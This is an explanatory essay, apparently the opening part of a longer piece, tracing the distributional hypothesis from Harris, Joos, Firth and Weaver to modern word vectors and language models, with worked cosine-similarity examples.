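# The Distributional Hypothesis from Harris to Modern Language Models

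## What the hypothesis claims and the terms it uses

The distributional hypothesis is the claim that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar linguistic contexts, so a word's contexts carry information about its meaning. Linguists arrived at it in the 1950s. Most later writers credit the American linguist Zellig Harris (1909–1992), although he never stated it as an explicit hypothesis, as Lenci and Sahlgren note in their 2023 textbook *Distributional Semantics*. The field that grew from it, distributional semantics, represents a word's meaning by numbers computed from the contexts in which the word occurs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, draw on the same idea.

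Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the hypothesis with "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. Suppose a reader comes across ongchoi sauteed with garlic, ongchoi served over rice, and ongchoi leaves with salty sauces. The reader has already seen spinach, chard and collard greens in similar contexts, and may well conclude, without a definition or a look at the plant, that ongchoi is a leafy green too. It is, and another English name for it is water spinach. However, the reader already knew what garlic and rice are, which a computer program that starts from text alone does not.

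Researchers have used the name "distributional hypothesis" for several claims of very different strength. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### Corpus, distribution, form and meaning

A corpus is a body of recorded text or speech in which an investigator counts occurrences. Two words co-occur when both appear within a stretch of a chosen size, such as a few words, a sentence or a whole document. A word's environment, or context, is the other words in the same utterance or stretch of text, each in its position. In "she drank hot tea", the environment of "tea" is the preceding words "she", "drank" and "hot", in that order. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments. He used "selection" for the elements that occur with a given element in a particular position. The selection of "drank" for the object position,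 for example, might include "tea", "water" and "coffee". A corpus holds only a sample of what people say and write, and Harris expected no more than a rough approximation of any word's selection.

All these terms concern form, the observable sounds or characters of a language and their arrangement. Counting forms requires no knowledge of English, so a program can do it.

Meaning is harder to define. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, adopts the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between two kinds of competence with words. People who can use the word "cat" have inferential competence, which means they know how it connects with other words, for instance that cats are animals. They also have referential competence, which means they can match the word to the world, by naming a cat they see or finding a cat when they hear the word.

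Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it stands for. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a person who says "The cat is sleeping" at 5:35 one afternoon, using "the cat" to refer to a particular cat named Lola. A table of the words that occur near "cat" might help a program infer that cats sleep, but it can't show that the speaker means Lola.

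### Two relations between words

"Likeness of meaning" also differs from association. Tea and coffee are alike because both are hot drinks. Coffee and cup are not alike, since one is a drink and the other a manufactured object, but they are associated because people drink coffee out of cups. Jurafsky and Martin call this association relatedness and distinguish it from similarity.

Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, traces a closely related distinction to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure and sets it out in a small grid of sentences:

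| Subject | Verb | Adjective | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | adores | green | paint |
| he | likes | blue | dye |
| they | love | red | colour |

Words in the same row, such as "green" and "paint", stand in a syntagmatic relation, which means they occur together. Words in the same column, such as "green" and "blue", stand in a paradigmatic relation, which means a speaker could put one in place of the other, and choosing one excludes the other.

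Sahlgren objects that the distributional hypothesis, as people usually state it, doesn't specify which facts about distribution to collect or which kind of similarity to expect from them. In his refined version, counts of which words co-occur yield syntagmatic relations, and information about which words share neighbours yields paradigmatic ones.

Investigators lay out the counts differently to find syntagmatic and paradigmatic relations. For syntagmatic relations, they can make a table with a row for each word and a column for each document or passage. Two words get similar rows if they occur in the same passages. For paradigmatic relations, they use neighbouring words as the columns instead, and each cell counts how often the column word occurs within a fixed window around the row word, say two words on either side. Two words then get similar rows if they have the same neighbours, even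 if they never occur together. In Sahlgren's example, "to have a splendid time in Rome" and "to have a wonderful time in Rome", a window of one word on either side is enough to give "splendid" and "wonderful" similar rows.

Sahlgren built both kinds of table from one corpus, ten million words of English at high-school level, and looked up the nearest neighbours of "knife". They included "cut", "blade" and "spoon" when the columns were passages of about 150 words, and "hammer", "shovel", "pencil" and "spoon" when the table used a window of two words on each side. "Spoon" appears in both lists, so the two relations can hold between the same pair of words, though Sahlgren reports from earlier experiments that the two kinds of model overlap very little. The passage-based list also contained "Noni" and "Nimuk", a boy and his dog in a story in which a knife plays a key role. Their presence is an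 accident of the corpus, because such a table records a word's distribution in one collection of texts, which may differ a good deal from its distribution in the language.

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

Each row in these tables is a word vector, a list of numbers that represents a word and is based on its contexts. The columns below give invented counts of how often each word occurred near "drink", "cup" and "drive".

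| | drink | cup | drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| coffee | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Single cells show syntagmatic relations, such as the 8 for "tea" with "drink". Comparing whole rows brings out paradigmatic ones. For the comparison, think of each row as an arrow in a space with one dimension per column, starting at zero and ending at the point that the counts specify. The arrows for tea and coffee point almost the same way, and the arrow for car points elsewhere. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows agree in direction:

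cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors column by column and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. For tea and coffee:

(8×7 + 6×5 + 1×1) / (√101 × √75) = 87 / 87.03 ≈ 1.00

For tea and car:

(8×1 + 6×1 + 1×9) / (√101 × √83) = 23 / 91.56 ≈ 0.25

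Counts are never negative, so the score for two vectors of counts lies between 0, when the words share no contexts, and 1, when their counts are in the same proportions. Dividing by the lengths stops a word's overall frequency from affecting the score. If the corpus had twice as much text about tea, the counts for tea would double to 16, 12 and 2, but its scores would stay the same.

Real counts show the same pattern. In Jurafsky and Martin's Wikipedia figures, "digital" occurs near "data" 1,683 times, near "computer" 1,670 times and near "pie" 5 times. For "information" the counts are 3,982, 3,325 and 5, and for "cherry" they are 8, 2 and 442. The cosine of "digital" and "information" on these three columns is 0.996, although "information" occurs about twice as often near "data" and "computer". The cosine of "cherry" and "information" is 0.02. Jurafsky and Martin picked these columns to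 make the contrast visible. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most of its cells are zero. Researchers also commonly reweight the raw counts before comparing rows, for example by pointwise mutual information, which compares each count with the count expected by chance.

Language models also learn from contexts, but by prediction. A language model is a system trained to predict missing or following words from the surrounding text. In an example from a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model should give "all" a high probability and "of" a low one after "so long and thanks for". During training, a procedure compares each prediction with the word that follows in an enormous corpus and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that word more probable next time.

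### Three claims under one name

Sahlgren quotes several published wordings of the hypothesis, and two of them run in opposite directions. Rubenstein and Goodenough wrote in 1965 that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, while Pantel wrote in 2005 that words in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. Either statement could be true without the other. Even if all synonyms shared their contexts, some words that share contexts might still differ sharply in meaning. For example, "good" and "bad" both commonly precede "news".

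The hypothesis's most modest claim is that similarity in meaning correlates with similarity in distribution. To test this, a researcher needs a measure of similarity in meaning that does not come from a corpus, such as human ratings. In SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated from 0 to 10, "vanish" and "disappear" score 9.8, "muscle" and "bone" 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3. Sahlgren notes that several rating studies found high agreement among the raters, who judged quickly and without needing an explanation of what "similar" meant. The correlation holds if pairs with higher ratings also tend to have more similar distributions.

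A more practical claim is that one can therefore use distribution to estimate similarity of meaning. Garvin made this claim in 1962, in one of the first explicit definitions of distributional semantics. He suggested that a machine might group units that occur in similar environments, and that the groups would be of semantic interest. Tests of this claim have to include a method's errors, because its scores can correlate strongly with human judgments across a whole set of word pairs and still be regularly wrong in one way, such as giving "good" and "bad" a high score. A researcher takes the word pairs that the method scores as most similar, counts how many of them people would also call similar, and examines what went wrong with the rest.

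Lenci's weak version of the hypothesis covers both the correlation and its use as a method. It holds that a word's meaning helps determine which contexts the word can appear in, and linguists work back from those contexts to the meaning. Lenci compares meaning to a latent variable, which can't be observed directly but accounts for the pattern in the data. One of his examples is Beth Levin's classification of English verbs. Levin grouped verbs by the sentence patterns they share, then looked for an element of meaning common to each group that might explain those patterns. A linguist can use this method whether they believe meanings are concepts in the mind, relations to things in the world, or something else.

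The strong version is a psychological claim that people form an abstraction from the many contexts in which they meet a word, and that this process has a causal role in giving the word its meaning for them. Lenci finds this view in the work of the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles. A correlation between ratings and distributions, however high, cannot establish the strong version, because the weak version predicts the same correlation. For example, "tea" and "coffee" may both occur near "drink" because people drink both and talk about it. Evidence for the strong version would have to come from experiments that change the contexts in which people meet a word, hold their other experience fixed, and test whether their understanding of the word changes.

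Work on the verb "cause", summarised by Lenci, comes closer to this than similarity scores do. "Cause" tends to occur with unpleasant events, and Onnis and colleagues argue that this pattern has given the verb itself a negative connotation. They report experiments in which such tendencies affected how people process sentences. The results suggest that readers are sensitive to the pattern, but it is harder to establish whether the pattern created the negative connotation or grew out of it, because people have known the word since childhood.

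Even the strong version does not claim that distribution accounts for all of meaning. Lenci holds that contexts determine meaning "at least in part", and he concedes that someone could read many pages about aardvarks without learning to recognise one in a zoo. This counts against the view that text is sufficient for meaning, but it does not refute the strong version. That version could be true mainly of words such as "society" and "idea", which people most probably learn through language, and less so of words such as "dog" or "walk".

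Sahlgren makes a stronger claim, though it is about meaning rather than minds. He argues that distributional models are complete accounts of meaning if one accepts the structuralist view on which they rest, in which the only meanings are the syntagmatic and paradigmatic relations between words. On that view, meanings are "in the text" rather than in people's heads or out in the world, so the complaint that the models lack knowledge of the world is irrelevant. No experiment could refute this position directly, since it rests on a decision about what to count as meaning. One can still ask how much it covers of what people want from an account of meaning. It might cover inference between sentences, if relations between words turn out to be rich enough to support it, but it excludes reference from the start.

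## Harris's "Distributional Structure" and its structuralist roots

Most of Zellig Harris's 1954 paper is about how to write a grammar. Harris wanted to show that linguists can describe a language by stating where its parts occur relative to one another, and that such a description is "complete without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". The passage on difference of meaning, which later writers cite for the distributional hypothesis, fills less than two of the paper's seventeen pages. Its idea was a by-product of his work on grammar. His grammar left out some facts, such as which adjectives people actually use with which nouns, and he saw that these facts could serve as a rough measure of difference in meaning.

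### What Harris inherited

The idea that linguistic elements get their identity from their differences goes back to Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Cours de linguistique générale* appeared in 1916. Sahlgren explains it through Saussure's comparison with chess, where a bishop is a bishop because it moves differently from a king. Saussure called the role of a sign its *valeur*, or value. The French *mouton* and the English "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but they differ in value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat and French does not.

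Harris took more from Leonard Bloomfield, the leading American linguist of the generation before him. Bloomfield defined the meaning of an utterance as the situation in which a speaker produces it, together with the hearer's response. On that definition, a full account of "I'm hungry" would have to cover the speaker's body, the food in the house and whatever the hearer does next. Henry Hiż writes in the obituary *Zellig S. Harris* that Bloomfield and his contemporary Edward Sapir both wanted to understand meaning, but knew of no scientific way to examine it in all its social manifestations, so they worked from the relative positions of segments of speech. Harris also adopted Bloomfield's advice not to settle for "it's due to meaning" as an explanation, because a linguist who keeps looking often finds a formal regularity.

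Harris's 1951 book *Methods in Structural Linguistics* turned this attitude into procedures. The book restricts linguistics to how freely the parts of an utterance occur relative to each other, in a passage Bruce Nevin quotes in his introduction to a 2002 collection on Harris's influence. Speech does not come divided into units, and no two pronunciations are physically identical, so the procedures need a starting point. Harris used a pair test, in which one native speaker repeats a few utterances in any order and a second guesses which one was said each time. If the second speaker can reliably tell "pin" from "bin", the two contrast. If the guesses are no better than chance, the utterances count as repetitions. The listener judges only whether the sounds are the same and never has to report what they mean. The linguist uses these contrasts to set up phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish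 one word from another.

Martin Joos, a linguist at the University of Wisconsin, held the strictest view of meaning. *Description of Language Design* (Joos, 1950) presented linguistics as discrete mathematics, in which two things are either identical or absolutely different. Joos wrote that if you draw a loop around your nose with lipstick, another person will object that it takes in too much or too little, because nobody can say exactly where a nose ends. The word, however, is either singular "nose" or plural "noses", with nothing in between. Joos left everything that varies by degree to other sciences, including the part of meaning that concerns the real world.

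The same article also treated language as a system of conditional probabilities, as Brunila and LaViolette note in *What company do words keep?* (2022). Here, a conditional probability is the chance that an item occurs given the items around it. Such probabilities seem to allow for degrees again, but Joos (1957) reconciled the two ideas in *Meaning In Relation To MT*, a paper on machine translation. Grammar uses only the ends of the probability scale. "This men" has a probability of zero, and something has to come between the two words, as in "this group of men". The rest of the scale belongs to meaning, or at least to what Joos called "inside meaning", the statistics of an item's occurrence in context with other items. "This group of men" is more common than "this flock of men", which is part of the inside meaning of "group" and "flock".

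Joos contrasted this with "outside meaning", or reference, but argued that machine translation could ignore the difference. He expected language and people's handling of things to have the same structure, because people constantly pass knowledge between the two. For example, windows are made of glass and can break, and the word "window" often occurs with "glass", "broken" and "wash". But Joos had already given a reason to doubt this when he noted that how often people say something is a separate question from how often it is true. People seldom make perfectly true remarks such as "I have never heard a green horse smoke a dozen oranges." Corpus statistics therefore reflect what people find worth mentioning as well as what the world is like.

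### A grammar built without meaning

Harris made much the same distinction as Joos. He held that a linguist can group all the elements of a language into classes and state exactly how the classes combine, but can give only a probability, based on frequency in a sample, that a particular member of one class will occur beside a particular member of another. For example, English adjectives can stand before nouns, but the linguist can give only a probability for "green" before "horse".

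But Harris didn't want to begin with those probabilities. Some engineers and mathematicians had tried to state directly how each element's occurrences depart from equal probability. Harris conceded that such a list could be complete for a finite sample, but thought it of little interest because it gives no simple overall description. It also doesn't put the large restrictions before the small ones, so an investigator who stops halfway may have missed the most important facts. Statements about classes can go from the general to the particular, so an investigator who stops early still has an approximation that later statements would only correct. A modern table of word counts is closer to such a list than to the grammar Harris wanted.

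Harris excluded meaning from the evidence because he knew of no independent structure of meanings that exactly parallels the structure of language. A person's store of meanings grows and changes while their language stays fairly constant. People have ideas and feelings that they can't readily put into words. Sound change, borrowing and forgotten metaphors can leave one form with several unconnected meanings. A linguist who turned to meaning whenever the analysis became difficult would be relying on something whose structure differed from that of language or had not been worked out.

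As an example, Harris asked how many morphemes "persist" and "person" each contain. Textbooks usually define a morpheme as the smallest piece of language with a meaning, such as "boy" or "-hood" in "boyhood". That definition is little help with "persist" because it is hard to say what "per-" or "-sist" means. But "-sist" also appears in "consist" and "resist", and "per-" appears in "pertain", alongside "contain" and "retain". These words also occur in similar places in sentences. "Person" belongs to no such set, so Harris counted it as one morpheme and "persist" as two. He let linguists use meaning to guess at an analysis, but they had to decide by checking which pieces can replace one another in a regular pattern.

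In Cherokee, Harris often had no obvious meaning to guess from. The prefixes of Cherokee verbs show who does something and to whom, but no small set of sounds in them consistently means "I". Harris compared verbs with different stems that occurred in the same sentence environments, and looked for an element their prefixes might share. One morpheme he arrived at seems to mean "you" in the verb for "you and I are hungry" and somebody else in "I and another are hungry". He glossed it as roughly "another person, you as first choice". He added that speakers might have no such central meaning, and might even treat the element as two morphemes that sound alike.

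These examples test a division into morphemes that someone has already proposed. Harris also described a procedure for proposing one. Starting with a given utterance, the linguist collects many others that begin with the same phoneme and counts how many different phonemes come second in them. The linguist then counts the different phonemes that come next in utterances that share the first two phonemes, the first three, and so on, and puts a tentative boundary wherever the count peaks.

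The following year Harris gave counts for "He's clever". He transcribed "he" as three phonemes, h, i and y, and the "s" of "he's" as z.

| Beginning of the utterance | Number of different phonemes that can follow |
|---|---|
| h | 9 |
| hi | 14 |
| hiy ("he") | 29 |
| hiyz ("he's") | 29 |
| hiyzk | 11 |
| hiyzkl | 7 |

The count rises to 29 after "he", stays there after "he's", and then falls. The two peaks mark two boundaries, which separate "he", "'s" and whatever begins with k. The procedure works because English words can begin with about 29 different phonemes, but the choice narrows once a word has started. After "he's k-", the word could be "covered", "coming", "crazy" or "cured", but only 11 phonemes can come next, and after "he's kl-" only 7. Harris counted the different phonemes that can occur in each position and ignored their frequency.

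Counting backwards from the end of an utterance provides a check on the forward count. In "It disturbs me", 15 phonemes can follow "it dis-", which suggests a boundary there, but only two can come before "-turbs me" (the s of "disturbs" and the r of "perturbs"), which suggests no boundary. Sometimes both counts are wrong at the same point. "The silo walls were up" begins like "the sigh" and ends like "low walls were up", so both counts put a boundary in the middle of "silo". Harris therefore required a further check of whether the proposed pieces recur in a patterned way elsewhere.

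### Oculist, eye-doctor and lawyer

Harris admitted that distribution does not give ideal coverage. The ending "-ness" attaches to many words but "-hood" to few, and not every adjective occurs with every noun. The regularities become much weaker between one sentence and the next. Harris wrote that people tend to say meaning alone decides at these points. He agreed that meaning influences what speakers choose to say, but their choices build up a stock of combinations, which influences later choices and which a linguist can study for regularities.

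Not every adjective occurs with every noun, and Harris treated this unevenness as a measure of difference in meaning. If people consider words A and B more different in meaning than A and C, he wrote, the distributions of A and B will often differ more than those of A and C.

Harris illustrated the idea with "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". As a corpus grows, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same environments. The exceptions include "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name" and a sentence about a man who was told that Burns was an oculist but didn't realise he could go to Burns for an eye examination, because he didn't know the professional titles. "Lawyer" is absent from many more of the environments of "oculist" than "eye-doctor" is. People say that the same oculist has examined their eyes for twenty years, and that oculists have opticians print their prescription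 blanks, but they don't say these things about lawyers.

A linguist can test this without finding the sentences in a corpus, by removing "oculist" from a sentence and asking informants, the native speakers who supply data, to fill the gap with any words they wish. In most sentences some will offer "eye-doctor", but in the sentence about professional titles they generally won't. The linguist must not ask for words with the same meaning, because that would assume what the test is supposed to measure. The evidence is how often such environments occur with each word, or whether informants produce the word when they are free to choose. Whether the sentence would be true with "lawyer" in it doesn't matter, even though some lawyer may well examine eyes.

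Harris then extended the comparison into a general classification, in which the overlap of two elements' environments determines the relation between them:

| Environments of A and B | Harris's description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical throughout | Free variants | Two pronunciations of "economics" |
| Almost the same, but A's always contain something that B's never do | Complementary alternants | "knife" and the "knive-" of "knives" |
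| Always different in some regular way | A relation that depends on the difference, such as dialect | "ain't" and "am not" |
| Almost identical, except chiefly for sentences that contain both | Synonyms | "oculist" and "eye-doctor" |
| Partly shared | Different meanings | "oculist" and "lawyer" |
| Never the same | Different grammatical classes | "oculist" and "very" (not Harris's example) |

When two words share only some of their environments, the difference in their meanings corresponds roughly to the difference in their environments. Harris wanted the calculation to weigh the number of different environments against the number of shared ones, and to count certain kinds of difference more heavily, but he gave no formula. He also reported no counts for these words. His statements about "oculist" and "lawyer" are predictions about what a large enough corpus would contain.

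In this passage, Harris's statement that distributions "often" differ more where people see a greater difference in meaning is an empirical claim that could turn out false. His statement that "we say" two elements are synonyms if their environments match in a certain way is a definition, so no corpus could refute it. Even his own example fits this definition only because of the word "chiefly", since the sentence about Burns separates "oculist" from "eye-doctor" but contains only one of them. Someone who used the definition alone could sort words by distribution and call the result meaning without finding out whether speakers agree.

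### The limits Harris set, and Bar-Hillel's dissent

Harris made modest claims for the measure. He said the structure of language resembles that of meaning in various respects, but denied that it matches any independent structure of meaning one-to-one. He also wrote that linguists cannot fully define a morpheme's meaning from its co-occurrents, but can measure roughly how far two selections differ and say something about the difference in meaning.

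The measure also depends on the corpus. Harris wanted linguists to work from utterances people had produced rather than ask speakers about the rules of their language, since speakers are not aware of all the details. But many combinations are too rare to look for in ordinary recordings, so he recommended eliciting them. An investigator says "The pianist..." and asks a speaker to finish the sentence in many ways, then does the same with "The pianist who...". The two lists of verbs should be about the same, which shows that "who" takes its selection of verbs from the noun before it. An investigator can also elicit both "The kids saw Mary" and "Mary saw the kids", but speakers who say "The kids saw the movie" will hardly ever say "The movie saw the kids", even though it is grammatical.

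The people whose speech makes up an ordinary corpus presumably avoid sentences like "The movie saw the kids" because movies can't see. So even though Harris's procedures don't use meaning to analyze a corpus, meaning still affects which sentences the corpus contains.

A word's distribution also depends on whose language the corpus represents. Harris's 1951 book assumed that a person or community usually speaks one consistent dialect. Brunila and LaViolette recall that William Labov, a founder of sociolinguistics, replied that he had found most New Yorkers too inconsistent in their own speech for this to hold. A mixed corpus may combine the habits of people who use the same word differently.

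Harris thought the relations described by a distributional analysis really hold in the data, but he treated whether they also exist in speakers as a separate question of fact. Before logicians began to use "analyticity", English already had "analytic", "periodic" and "periodicity", so a linguist could have predicted the new word from the pattern. That would not show that speakers already had a habit of forming such words, because they might have made the connection only when they needed the word. Harris did think that speakers, like linguists, work from partial similarities among the utterances they have heard, and he expected most major features of the structure to show up in speaking habits. Here he leaned towards the strong version of the distributional hypothesis but did not assert it.

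The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel rejected even the modest claim. Harris credited him in a footnote with suggesting the pair "oculist" and "eye-doctor", and added that Bar-Hillel "considers that distributional correlates of meaning differences cannot be established". In an argument he published in the same period, Bar-Hillel agreed that formal procedures could replace appeals to meaning up to a point, and that distributional procedures might be enough for rules of sentence construction. But he thought them inadequate for rules about the logical properties and relations of sentences.

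The oculist example illustrates the objection. If Burns is an oculist, it follows that Burns is an eye-doctor. Comparing the environments of the two words can show that they are very close, but closeness is a matter of degree, whereas a sentence either follows from another or does not. Bar-Hillel proposed additional formal rules, of the kind logicians write, rather than a return to intuition. His objection counts against the larger hope that a distributional description would make every other account of meaning unnecessary. Harris's correlation could still hold for most pairs of words, even if no measure of overlap determined which sentences follow from which.

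### Meaning as departure from equal probability

In his later work Harris made the unequal probabilities, once peripheral, central to his theory, for a reason that applies only to linguistics. Unlike chemists, who can describe chemicals in words, linguists have to describe language in language, and even an artificial notation must eventually be defined in ordinary words. Nevin quotes Harris's conclusion that, without an outside language in which to define the elements, an investigator can find the structure of a language only in the fact that some combinations of its parts are more probable than others.

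Suppose that ten nouns could follow "the oculist examined my", and each did so one time in ten. After hearing the opening words, a listener would have no reason to expect one noun over another. If "eyes" follows six times in ten and "taxes" almost never, the combinations depart from equal probability, and on Harris's later view words get their meaning from such departures. Brunila and LaViolette cite *A Theory of Language and Information* (1991) for this position.

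The position owes something to information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, but goes beyond it. Information theory does not deal with the content of particular texts, as Nevin (1988) points out in a review of Harris's *Language and Information*. Two words can be equally improbable, and so carry the same amount of information, even if different neighbours make each of them likely. Harris was interested in which neighbours make a given word likely.

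He built a grammar on this basis, in which some words are operators and others are their arguments. Harris (1986), in the lectures *Language and Information*, set out three constraints. The partial-order constraint determines which words must be present before another can enter a sentence. "Sleeps" needs something like "the child", and "because" needs two whole statements, as in "the child sleeps because the house is quiet". Under the likelihood constraint, some permitted words are likelier than others, so "sleeps" is likelier with "child" than with "stone". The reduction constraint lets speakers shorten or drop words that are so likely in their position that they add little information. In "I can play the piano and Mary can too", the listener can supply the second "play the piano". Harris held that the first two constraints carry all the substantive information in a sentence, and that reduction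 mostly changes its form.

This part of his work had few readers outside his own circle. In a 1994 review of *A Theory of Language and Information*, Langendoen wrote that Harris had spent four decades in virtual isolation and that mainstream linguists almost never cited him.

Likelihoods vary with the subject, and Harris accounted for this with the idea of a sublanguage, introduced in *Mathematical Structures of Language* (1968). A sublanguage is a subset of a language's sentences that is closed under some of the language's grammatical operations. If one of these operations is joining two sentences with "and", for example, joining any two sentences in the subset must give another sentence in the subset. A sublanguage can also have restrictions that the whole language lacks. Harris and several colleagues analysed immunology research papers in this way, separating statements about the science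 itself from framing phrases such as "we hypothesize".

Distributional analysis did not always produce tidy word classes, even in such a narrow field, where one might expect them to come close to the categories that specialists use. According to Nevin, James Munz examined about 50 articles on the digitalis family of heart drugs and found that the words for classes of things overlapped in complex and partly ad hoc ways, and changed over time. Munz could build these relations into the grammar only by making it more complicated.

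### The dispute over what Harris meant

Commentators disagree about the role of meaning in Harris's work. Nevin (1993), in *A minimalist program for linguistics*, finds a lifelong concern with the analysis of meaning in Harris's writings. Nevin rejects the received view that Harris wanted to derive grammars mechanically from a corpus without reference to meaning, and that the generative linguists around Noam Chomsky overthrew his approach. Brunila and LaViolette contrast Harris with the British linguist J. R. Firth, and describe Harris's theory as concerned exclusively with the internal workings of linguistic forms. They also cite the historian Jacqueline Léon's remark that calling his approach "semantics" is a bit of an oxymoron.

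Sahlgren takes a position between them. In this reading, Harris excluded meaning from linguistic explanations but believed that any meaning that is truly part of language must have a distributional side. Such meaning consists of differences between words and does not include reference.

The 1954 paper supports Sahlgren's account of the method. Harris did not accept meaning as evidence when he decided that "persist" has two morphemes, but he thought the finished analysis could help measure differences in meaning. Nevin's description and the received view are both accurate but incomplete, because the first covers the results of the analysis and the second covers the evidence for it.

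Harris's wording changed on whether distribution yields meaning itself or only some facts about it. In 1954 he wrote "correlates" and spoke only of "certain aspects of meaning". In his 1968 book, quoted by Sahlgren, he wrote that linguistic meanings "can only be due to the relations" among the elements of the structure. Brunila and LaViolette, drawing on Nevin, likewise report that for Harris form constitutes the meanings of language and does not merely correlate with them. Brunila and LaViolette read the oculist passage as an account of how to induce the meanings of the three words, but Harris described only a way to estimate how far apart the words are. A linguist could learn from it that "oculist" is closer to "eye-doctor" than to "lawyer" without learning that any of them refers to a person.

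## Firth, Weaver and Chomsky in the 1950s

The British linguist J. R. Firth (1890–1960) held Britain's first chair of general linguistics, at the University of London. In a 1957 summary of his theory, he wrote the best-known line about words and their contexts: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" *Back to Bacon* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls this the implicit slogan of language-model research. Firth, though, considered a word's company only one part of its meaning and thought other parts lay outside the text.

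### Meaning by collocation

Firth's central proposal in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (Firth, 1957) was to split meaning into several "modes", much as a prism splits light. A linguist describes a text at one level after another, including its social situation, the words that habitually occur together, its grammar and its sounds. To illustrate purely grammatical meaning, Firth made up sentences such as "My doctor's great grandfather will be singeing the cat's wings". This could not happen, but an English speaker can still tell who is doing what to what.

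Firth used the term "collocation" for the way a word habitually occurs with certain other words. His first examples are "You silly ass!" and "Don't be such an ass!", and he wrote that one of the meanings of "ass" is its habitual occurrence with words like those around it here. Similarly, "Cows give milk" indicates part of the meaning of "cows". People don't use "tigresses" or "lionesses" in such sentences, which already separates those words from "cows" in meaning.

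Firth called collocation an order of "mutual expectancy", in which each word leads people to expect the other. Brunila and LaViolette compare this with pointwise mutual information, but Firth's procedure involved no calculation. He told linguists to choose a limited field of language, collect all of a word's collocations in it, sort them into a few groups, and write a definition for each group. "Light", for instance, contrasts with "dark" in some collocations and with "heavy" in others.

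Firth also warned readers not to confuse collocation with context. By context he meant the "context of situation", an idea from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, for whom he had once worked as an assistant. The context of situation covers the people taking part, what they say and do, the relevant objects and events, and the effect of the words. For "You silly ass!", a linguist might ask whether the speaker is a friend, what the other person has just done, and whether that person laughs. Firth's student T. F. Mitchell took this approach to market trading in Cyrenaica, now part of Libya, relating what buyers and sellers said to their activities, attitudes, trades and class origins.

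Firth admitted that linguists had no agreed method for classifying situations. Anyone with a corpus can count collocations, but a corpus seldom records details of the situation, such as how listeners reacted. This may be one reason later researchers kept using collocations but dropped situations.

### How Firth and Harris came to stand for one doctrine

Brunila and LaViolette find that Harris and Firth, whom researchers now cite together, held divergent theories. Harris wanted a single system that describes a language through the arrangement of its forms. Firth rejected any single system and started from the situation in which people speak. Harris accepted that the situation helps people understand what someone says in it, but held that outside it words are "on their own".

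Firth and Harris also looked at different relations between words. Firth's remark about "ass" concerns a syntagmatic relation, since "silly" and "ass" occur together. Harris compared the whole environments of "oculist" and "eye-doctor" to see how far one could replace the other, which is a paradigmatic relation. So Firth's slogan doesn't by itself imply that words with similar company have similar meanings. He came closest to that claim with the cows and lionesses, where a difference in company goes with a difference in meaning. He had written about "contextual distribution" in 1935, but by 1957 he thought that distributional relations, though useful, should not be the main principle of an analysis. He also complained about colleagues who collected trivial facts in order to treat them statistically.

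Researchers only gradually began to cite Firth and Harris together. In 1993, in a journal's special issue on large corpora, Church and Mercer named Firth, Harris and Shannon as founders of a tradition that Chomsky's rationalism had overshadowed. Most papers on word vectors in the 1990s still cited neither Firth nor Harris. After the word-vector method word2vec appeared in 2013, papers frequently cited Harris, and often Firth as well, for the idea that similar words appear in similar contexts. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that researchers in the field follow Harris in practice and take their tagline from Firth.

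Firth led up to the slogan with a remark from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which he quoted as "the meaning of words lies in their use". The remark gives limited support to a claim about co-occurrence. According to Language Log, the passages Firth cited concern more general questions about meaning, which Wittgenstein approached through analogies with games.

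One of Wittgenstein's examples shows how use differs from co-occurrence. He imagined a language with only four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A builder calls one out, and an assistant brings that kind of stone. A transcript of the calls might show that "beam" usually follows "pillar", but it would leave out what the assistant does on hearing "slab", which is most of what the word is for. Neighbouring words are therefore evidence about use, and perhaps part of it, but Wittgenstein's "use" also includes what people do with words. That fits Firth's view that collocation is one mode of meaning among several.

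Language Log suggests the legal maxim *noscitur a sociis*, "it is known by its companions", as a closer match for Firth's slogan. When a word in a statute could mean several things, lawyers use the maxim to choose the meaning that best fits the words around it.

### Weaver's slit in the mask

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, thought a computer might do something similar. In *Translation*, a memorandum on using computers to translate, Weaver (1949) recalled a wartime story about a mathematician who deciphered a message of about 100 words without knowing it was in Turkish, a language he couldn't read. Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and he wondered whether statistics could help with translation too.

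A major obstacle was that many words have more than one meaning. Weaver imagined reading a book through an opaque mask with a hole one word wide. A reader who sees only "fast" can't tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole is widened to show N words on either side as well, the reader can decide once N is large enough. This must be true in principle, because the middle word of a well-written book is clear to someone who has read the whole book. The practical question was how small N could be and still give the right sense in a tolerable share of cases.

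Weaver expected N, the number of words needed on each side to choose a word's correct meaning, to vary by subject. It might be zero in an article on a known mathematical subject, and very low in chemistry or engineering. For a book on sociology, he doubted that five words on each side would be enough to choose correctly 98 per cent of the time. N could also differ from word to word, since "he" and "the" need no context. Perhaps the nearest 2N nouns would work better than the nearest 2N words.

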